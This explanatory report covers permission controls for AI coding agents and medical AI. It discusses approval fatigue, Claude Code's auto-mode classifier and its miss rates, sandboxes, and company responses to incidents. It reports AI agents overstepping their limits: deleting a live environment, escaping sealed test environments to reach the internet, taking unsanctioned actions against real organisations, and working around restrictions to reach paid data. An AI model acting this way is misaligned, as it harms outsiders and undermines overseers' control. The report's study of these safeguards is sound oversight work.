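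Habit is harder to separate from trust, since both lead people to read less before approving. Users who trust the agent have learned something about its reliability, but habit may only reflect having learned that clicking "approve" dismisses the prompt. Anthropic could rule out selection by following the same people from their first session to their 750th. To separate trust from habit, it would also have to test whether they still noticed a dangerous request.

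The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't stopped supervising. Someone who approves each action can prevent a mistake by refusing it, while someone who lets the agent run has to notice the mistake and step in. But interruptions may also rise because experienced users set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And an interruption can come too late, since an agent can delete a folder in less than a second.

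### How closely people read the prompts

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% and reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A careful reader would also accept 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. Users may reject plans because the plans are poor rather than dangerous.

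Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

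Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because roughly five in six testers missed the command even early in a session. Developers working on their own code have more to lose than the testers and may read more carefully.

Human review added very little to the automated check. Testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

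Developers describe themselves as more careful than this. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is probably higher. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Another described skipping review altogether when a delivery was due in three hours.

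Users relax more about some permissions than others. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 82.2% were more willing to grant a permission if the agent was working in an isolated environment.

Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. An auditor who can add permissions might see that a developer has approved the same command 40 times and propose a standing permission for it, but the developer may have read the request only twice.

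Developers who review their agents' code carefully don't necessarily read permission prompts carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the code afterwards may not reveal that an agent has read a file of passwords.

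Developers who gave their agents more autonomy didn't compensate by examining requests more closely, and often examined them less. Only 20% of those surveyed logged or audited what their agents did, so an audit of the permissions the other 80% granted would have few usage records to rely on.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, a classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, more recent versions start in auto mode on every plan.

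Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and any action covered by the user's narrower allow rules. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can usually review and undo them with version control. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project generally go to the classifier.

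The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second stage re-evaluates it with step-by-step reasoning. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This makes it harder for a persuasive agent, or an instruction planted in a web page, to influence the decision.

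The user's request limits what the agent may do. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a repository), the classifier should stop it from deleting branches on the shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. At Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked it, preventing an excessive grant that an access review might have found months later.

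When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

### Suspending the broad rules

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything its user could do.

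Claude Code ignores these broad rules while auto mode is on because they would let the commands most capable of causing damage bypass the classifier. It keeps narrower rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. It leaves the settings file unchanged, so the broad rules apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

Users have little reason to resist this reduction, because the classifier can approve the actions that the rule used to allow. A developer who allowed all Python commands probably wanted to run tests without interruption, and they usually still can in auto mode. If an audit deleted the same rule while the developer was approving actions manually, every test run could trigger a prompt again, and the developer might well switch to bypass mode.

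Keeping the old rules also has a drawback, because someone who tries auto mode for a week and then leaves it has the same excessive permissions as before. If someone has settled into auto mode, an auditor could delete their broad rules without interrupting their work, since those rules have no effect in that mode.

### What the classifier gets wrong

*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of out-of-scope actions that a checker approves. The false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

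| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the unnecessary blocks but lets through more of the dangerous actions. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block if the errors were independent. A false block usually leads only to a retry, because the agent can try something else.

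The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a significantly higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks, particularly because file edits can skip the classifier. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

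Anthropic's later figures are better, but they measure different things. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on simulated attacks supplied by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users and their tasks.

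Auto mode may add less protection against planted instructions, because newer models already resist most of them. In tests by the company Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode.

### Cursor's Auto-review

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar feature called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When it blocks one, the agent receives an explanation and can often continue in a safer way, so users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

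Cursor's 4% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4% because Cursor counts every block, right or wrong, while Anthropic counts only harmless actions that its classifier blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report what share of dangerous actions Auto-review lets through.

Cursor's classifier can open files in the project, which helps when an agent wants to run a script whose name doesn't make clear what it does. However, an attacker could put misleading text in those files. Anthropic's classifier relies mainly on the user's messages and the agent's actions.

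Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the policy or instructions were usually too vague, so Gomes and McPeak tightened them. An organisation could test its human reviewers the same way.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could instead settle some decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

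One group approved or refused each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of overreaching actions, the lowest share of any group. People who decided on every action blocked 60%, and those who had the model's help blocked 54%. After statistical adjustment, the gap between writing rules and deciding on every action was 20.1 percentage points. The gap between writing rules and having the model's help was less certain.

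Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make those decisions later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People with rules approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Fatigue doesn't easily explain the difference, because people with rules saw fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study can't show why they approved more.

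An auditor can tighten a permission by changing it from "allow" to "ask", but two-thirds of overreaching actions would still go ahead if users approved them as often as Yan's rule-writers did. Changing the permission to "never" would stop all of them, along with any legitimate use. In the study, "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 that the task required.

Every request for private data in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked no legitimate requests, yet only 10 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose one. They couldn't have known in advance that every request would be overreach, and if audits could only tighten permissions, people would probably be even more reluctant to choose "never".

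The study used a scripted day in which nobody risked their own money or data. The four categories were also very broad, and people might choose "ask" less often if they could write narrower rules, such as allowing messages only to certain colleagues.

### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" ("you only live once") is a nickname for running an agent without approval prompts. The reports cover both actual damage and discovered weaknesses. Of the cases where the chances of recovery were known, 40% involved permanent loss or other irreversible harm.

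In 80 reports, automatic approval contributed to the problem, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. These counts don't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody reports the sessions that go well. The 80 reports are 28% of the total, which is close to the 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions that start in bypass mode. The two figures cover different tools and periods, but they don't suggest that automatic approval is heavily over-represented among the reports.

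Zhong and colleagues also found that rigid policies contributed to 130 reports. Permissive policies allowed damage, and restrictive ones blocked legitimate work, which led users to remove protection. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user needed the agent to delete files for only one job, so a lease limited to the duplicates would have been much safer.

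A sandbox restricts the files or network connections that an agent's commands can reach, which can make many approval prompts unnecessary. Anthropic has reported that automatic approval within a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, a figure that Wang, Li and Tian cite. The user can loosen control inside the sandbox because it limits what the agent can reach. But sandboxes can also block legitimate work, such as a test that needs a file stored elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox push users to disable it entirely.

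Cursor and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use a Linux mechanism called Landlock for their sandboxes. As with OpenBSD's pledge, a running program can add restrictions but not remove them, so relaxing one means restarting the program. Zhong and colleagues consider this a poor fit for agents, whose needs are hard to predict.

Their alternative, YoloFS, lets the user tighten or loosen the rules for each file or folder while the agent works, but the agent can't change them. It also keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 tests with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still have rejected the changes. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's input less than half as often.

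If users can undo an action, they have less reason to forbid it in advance. Developers seem to agree. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible. But undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has leaked a password, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

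### How mistakes change what users allow

Users may tighten an agent's permissions themselves when they see it make a mistake. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 205 people imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

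With these mistakes, the proportion of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%. Part of the first change may be because fewer questions had mistakes, which gave participants fewer chances to choose any particular answer. That can't explain the second change, because fewer chances would have raised that figure.

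But people can only react to mistakes they notice. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

A permanent refusal can also make an assistant less useful long after the unnecessary request that prompted it. An assistant doesn't usually need a passport number to book a domestic flight, so a user might reasonably respond to a request for one with "never share". But the next trip may be abroad, and the assistant would then need the number and have no way to get it if the user couldn't reverse the decision.

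Hearing about incidents doesn't seem to make people more careful. In a survey of developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

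### Workarounds by users and agents

Many users avoid permission prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Unlike hospital staff who share passwords, they were using options the product provides. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) notes that repeated wrongful refusals may also lead users to disable a safeguard or grant broader permissions. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers tired of permission prompts were moving towards skipping the checks entirely.

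An audit of allow rules could miss the standing permission a developer grants by using bypass mode. A developer who always works in that mode has no need to write any rules, so the settings file might appear to follow least privilege. The auditor would also have to check which mode each session used.

When an agent tried another route after a refusal, one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues could not tell whether the new route respected the limits the developer had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users specify whether they are refusing a single action or the whole approach. Audits have the same problem, because removing an agent's permission to use a tool doesn't show whether its owner objects to the tool or to the result.

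## Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic: access cut after incidents

A developer whose agent deletes the wrong files can tighten its permissions on one computer, while a company can tighten permissions for all its engineers or for every model it is training. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic sharply cut their agents' access after incidents, and Amazon reportedly added checks on its engineers' changes.

Some of these restrictions have an end date, and others last until the company meets a condition, such as moving its agents to better-protected computers. A restriction with neither stays until somebody decides to change it. A tighten-only rule would make all of them permanent, even a two-week pause.

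### Amazon's Kiro outage

Amazon launched Kiro, a coding agent, in July 2025. That December, AWS engineers let it make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. The outage that followed lasted 13 hours.

Amazon called the event "extremely limited". It affected one service, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim that its AI tools were at the centre of a second AWS outage.

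By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon said the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected" because of a misconfigured role. It didn't say whether the engineer approved the deletion or Kiro never asked. Amazon blamed user error and argued that any other tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

The role was dangerous whoever used it. But an engineer with too much access may never think of deleting a live environment to make a change, while an agent may choose that as the simplest way to finish the job. An excess permission that did no harm for years can therefore become a serious risk once an agent can use it.

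Amazon responded with "numerous safeguards" but named only one, mandatory peer review for access to production (the live systems that customers rely on), and gave no end date for it. It didn't mention narrowing the engineer's role, although this looks like an easy case for tightening. Nobody had expected the engineer to hold the extra permissions, so removing them should have caused little disruption.

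Peer review, by contrast, takes a colleague's time whenever someone needs production access, including for an urgent repair. If engineers made 1,000 requests a week and each took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take about 167 hours. Amazon didn't estimate how much time the reviews would really take. It was also pressing engineers to use Kiro, with a target of 80% weekly use, and more work by agents could leave reviewers less time for each request.

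### The disputed sign-off and the 90-day reset

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week. In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but that this reference had been removed by the time staff met to discuss the incidents.

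Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure, planned to require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputes this, and told Roytburg that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower denial, that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change, so some changes might still need it.

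Roytburg also cites documents obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Some changes probably did get more scrutiny, but it is less clear whether the use of AI triggered it or it applied to any change in a critical system.

Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. It says an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If so, removing the agent's permission to change systems would not have helped, because the agent hadn't changed anything. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as wrong. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that Amazon also conceded its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". This suggests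 limiting how much of the site any single change can affect, whether a person or an agent makes it.

The reported 90-day "code safety reset" covered 335 of Amazon's most critical systems, according to *A Wake-Up Call for Enterprise AI* (2026). TelecomLive's *Amazon tightens reviews of AI-written code* describes it as a temporary measure to slow risky changes while Amazon built longer-term safeguards. A reset that began in mid-March would have ended in mid-June. Both reports date from the start of the reset, so they describe what Amazon planned but not whether it later dropped the checks, extended them or made some permanent.

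### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's restrictions applied to models inside its own research systems. Much of this research uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. During this training, models often act as agents that run code and use tools, so pausing a training run suspends all of the run's permissions at once.

The first restrictions came after OpenAI's models got out of a sealed test environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then examined the remaining jobs one at a time. Some resumed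 under the new controls, and others needed further changes first.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. OpenAI described the pause only after it ended, so it is unclear whether the company set the length in advance or resumed when the work was done.

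Two other restrictions were still in force when OpenAI published its account on August 18. Its largest planned training run was on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Many jobs using Astra, a forthcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, were waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. Cutting access across the board also interrupts the work that might make wider access safe, so restoring that work early can shorten the whole interruption.

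Some of the changes resembled those an ordinary audit might lead to. For example, OpenAI reduced standing permissions in its research environment and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It had no obvious reason to reverse these changes when training resumed, since the agents could still run with narrower permissions.

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. It estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, though the overhead varies widely between jobs. If both had to share a fixed amount of computing power, the models would have about 17% less for their own work.

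### A second pause and training without the internet

On September 20, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It set no date for resuming. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that training would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* records that the pause ended on October 1.

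The second pause came about a month after OpenAI described its new security measures. The August work was evidently incomplete, and OpenAI had written at the time that it had only started to implement the stronger requirements. A longer pause in August would not necessarily have prevented the September incident, because a pause is useful for the repairs people make during it, and they might not have made the right one in an extra month.

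Confidence in the safeguards is also a condition that only OpenAI could judge. During the pause, the company proposed a more demanding one in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, writing that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that a case for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as those. Even an imperfect written case would give a second person something to check before the permissions were restored.

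OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the same week. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps an agent get past ordinary obstacles, but it may also make the agent more likely to look for a way around a missing permission. Cutting a persistent agent's access may therefore require closer monitoring as well.

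KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training when it resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, writes that OpenAI will no longer allow such access. OpenAI thus replaced a complete but temporary pause with a narrower restriction that appears to have no end date or condition for lifting it. The restriction was still in force in November.

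*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports two controls that support the ban. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. In August, OpenAI was aiming to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the job. The new mechanism is much faster, but the 35 seconds start with the order, so the total delay still depends on how quickly a person or a monitor notices the problem.

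The ban applies only during training. OpenAI has separate rules for research, use by its own staff and public release, and it reviews a model before moving it to the next stage. A model can therefore later gain access it didn't have during training.

One drawback of the ban is that a model may first use the live internet when it starts working for staff or customers. Developers can teach a model to browse with stored copies of websites, but a mistake on a stored copy affects no one. OpenAI would have to find out later whether the model is equally careful with a real form on a real website. The company doesn't seem to have published an estimate of how much the ban slows research or limits the models' abilities.

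### Anthropic's pause on cyber evaluations

On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. An outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake. Days later the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident in its own testing. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

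Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Both had resumed by August 31, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out the new rules. Cyber evaluations now run by default in a strengthened sandbox without internet access. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic and the outside evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its agreed limits. AISI has also stopped enabling internet access by default.

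Anthropic therefore narrowed the baseline but kept a way to add internet access for a particular test. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar approach for ordinary agents, although at Anthropic people decide on each exception and there is no budget.

Under the new rules, evaluators should also check that every exercise can be solved. Anthropic explains that when a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to complete the task, which makes them more likely to go out of bounds. Cutting access can create this situation. If an evaluator removes internet access from a test that depends on it, the agent still has its assignment but no permitted way to carry it out. The same applies to an audit at any company, so whoever removes a permission should also find out which of the agent's tasks depend on it, then change or cancel those tasks.

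Evaluators also have to verify the sandbox's configuration before each evaluation. In the July incidents, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic now wants instructions to forbid internet use instead of claiming that it is impossible. An auditor could make the same mistake by trusting a list of an agent's permissions without testing what the agent can reach.

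Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. Most had restarted by the end of August, with a new classifier to detect escape attempts. Some remained paused until a person could review them, and others until Anthropic had updated the classifier. Because each group had its own condition for restarting, the safer environments could resume before the most troublesome ones.

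### What earlier tightening at Anthropic missed

Anthropic had spent months reducing access before these incidents. Starting in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and some researchers to security and safeguards, and it paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Most had done so by early summer.

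Among other things, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections by default. Anthropic doesn't say how long the 150 engineers spent on this work, but three months each would come to about 37 years of engineering time. It also doesn't say how much the later pauses cost.

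Anthropic acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. The access that led to the July incidents was outside the programme, so a count of the permissions removed would have made the programme look more thorough than it was. The tightening may well have prevented other incidents, but a company can keep removing permissions from the systems it knows best and still leave a dangerous one in a system that nobody thought to audit.

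### Anthropic's restriction on live web access

In October, Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). These included Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the earlier incidents.

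Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This appears to go further than the August rule, which covered only cyber evaluations. The October cases came from both Anthropic's evaluations and its internal use of Claude, but the restriction Southern describes covers only the evaluations. It would not stop an agent that an employee uses for everyday work from causing the same kind of problem.

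The August rule allowed exceptions, and there is a good case for allowing some here too. Anthropic learned about some of this behaviour by testing Claude on live websites. If it tests only on imitations, the tests will harm fewer outsiders, but Anthropic may learn less about how Claude treats real websites, and customers could be the first to discover a problem. A few live tests, with the website owner's consent and a monitor that can stop them, would still provide some of this evidence.

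### Deadlines, conditions and open-ended restrictions

The table lists the main restrictions by how they end.

| Company | Restriction | End date or condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Reported 90-day reset | End date, around mid-June 2026 | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Two-week training pause | Two weeks, possibly not set in advance | Lifted |
| OpenAI | Largest training run on hold | More evidence of alignment | Still on hold on August 18 |
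| OpenAI | September pause | Confidence in additional safeguards | Lifted on October 1 |
| Anthropic | Pause on cyber evaluations | New safeguards in place | Replaced by a no-internet default with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Pause on higher-risk training environments | Review or a better classifier | Mostly lifted by August 31 |
| Amazon | Peer review for production access | Neither stated | In force in February 2026 |
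| Amazon | Reported senior sign-off | Neither stated | Amazon disputes that it exists |
| OpenAI | No internet in frontier training | Neither stated | In force in November 2026 |
| Anthropic | No live web in internal evaluations | Unclear | In force in October 2026 |

An end date stops an emergency measure from becoming permanent just because nobody remembers to lift it. But if Amazon's longer-term safeguards had not been ready after 90 days, it would have had to choose between lifting the checks too soon and breaking its promise to engineers. Engineers might also postpone risky changes until the checks end. The reset would then seem to work well for 90 days, and a burst of incidents might follow. To judge the reset fairly, Amazon would need to compare incidents per change before, during and after it.

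Conditions require evidence before access is restored, so they are better suited to a danger that someone can fix. Their quality varies a lot. Anyone with access to OpenAI's systems could check whether it had moved a job to a more secure environment, but not whether its leaders were confident enough. Even a precise condition depends on the people who apply it. When Anthropic reviewed its training environments in the spring, it required staff to fix any that its monitors had flagged. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

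An open-ended restriction makes sense where the permission is dangerous and the work rarely needs it. Internet access during frontier training may qualify, if stored web pages are an adequate substitute. But with no date or event to prompt a review, nobody may check whether they are. A company could set a review date and still keep the restriction in place by default. Someone would then have to look at what the restriction had prevented and what work it had blocked.

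It is reasonable to argue that these companies should have made access harder to restore. They set their own conditions for resuming, decided when they had met them, and had strong commercial reasons to resume quickly. OpenAI's second pause within weeks of the first adds to the suspicion that it resumed too early. An outside reviewer with the power to delay a resumption would address this concern.

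A tighten-only rule would forbid the resumption, which could make companies slower to cut access in the first place. OpenAI could stop a large part of its research at once because it expected to restart the work in a safer form. If every cut had been permanent, its managers would probably have spent longer arguing about which jobs to stop while the agents kept running. If they had stopped the jobs anyway, they could have avoided the rule by moving the work to a new cluster.

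## Utah's prescribing pilots: oversight loosened in planned stages

OpenAI and Anthropic cut their agents' access after incidents and then worked out how to restore it. Utah has set conditions in advance for giving medical AI more independence. The AI starts under close supervision, physicians check it less as evidence builds up, and a serious failure brings back close supervision.

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health assesses patients' acne and prescribes treatment. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that it will run for a year. An earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. In both pilots, the AI can only propose prescriptions at first. If it does well, it gains permission to send them to a pharmacy without a physician's prior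 approval.

### What loosens and what stays fixed

According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises the pilots with the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's physicians. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the stages slightly differently. In its account, two physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage, and the final stage involves monthly audits of at least 10% of cases.

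At every stage, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. Automatic rules called hard stops block certain patients or refer them to a physician. These patients include anyone under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

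The state can therefore relax supervision without adding drugs to the list. This is safer than doing both at once, because the AI's unsupervised mistakes will mostly involve creams and gels.

A tighten-only rule would prohibit this approach. Utah would have had to either let the AI prescribe alone from the start, before anyone had evidence that it was safe, or require prior approval forever. Always requiring two physicians' approval would be expensive for a service that starts at $4.99 a month, and patients might as well see one physician directly.

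### What the AI must do to advance

To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and miss no hard stops, as well as reaching its 100th patient. The office wants this record to cover "hundreds of cases", so 100 patients with one prescription each might not be enough. The company must then apply to move up, and it stays at its current stage if it misses a benchmark.

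Users of coding agents often stop reading permission requests out of habit, without any comparable test of whether the agent has become more reliable.

The AI can also lose this permission. Nolla must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and physicians then immediately go back to reviewing every prescription. The FAQ doesn't explain what the company would have to show to regain the permission. It also describes no automatic return to full review if agreement with physicians slips from 97% to 93% without a severe event, so regulators would have to notice the decline and step in. They can end a pilot at any time and for any reason.

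Each pilot has an initial period of no more than 12 months, and the office can grant up to two one-year extensions. Without an extension, the ordinary rules apply again.

The public can read the signed agreements and the office's annual report to the legislature. Companies send the state monthly safety summaries and quarterly figures on agreement with physicians, hard stops, referrals and complaints. The state has published summaries of Doctronic's reports, but it doesn't seem to have published any results for Nolla yet.

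### The earlier pilot for renewals

Doctronic's AI has handled renewals since January 2026. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old prescription or pill bottle. The AI then checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. It refers complicated cases to a physician and can't change a dose or start a new drug.

*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets out the original stages. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lists measures for judging the AI, such as how often physicians agree with it and how often pharmacists refer a case to a physician, but sets no threshold for any of them.

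| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Task | New acne prescriptions | Renewals |
| Medicines | Short list of skin treatments | About 190 common drugs |
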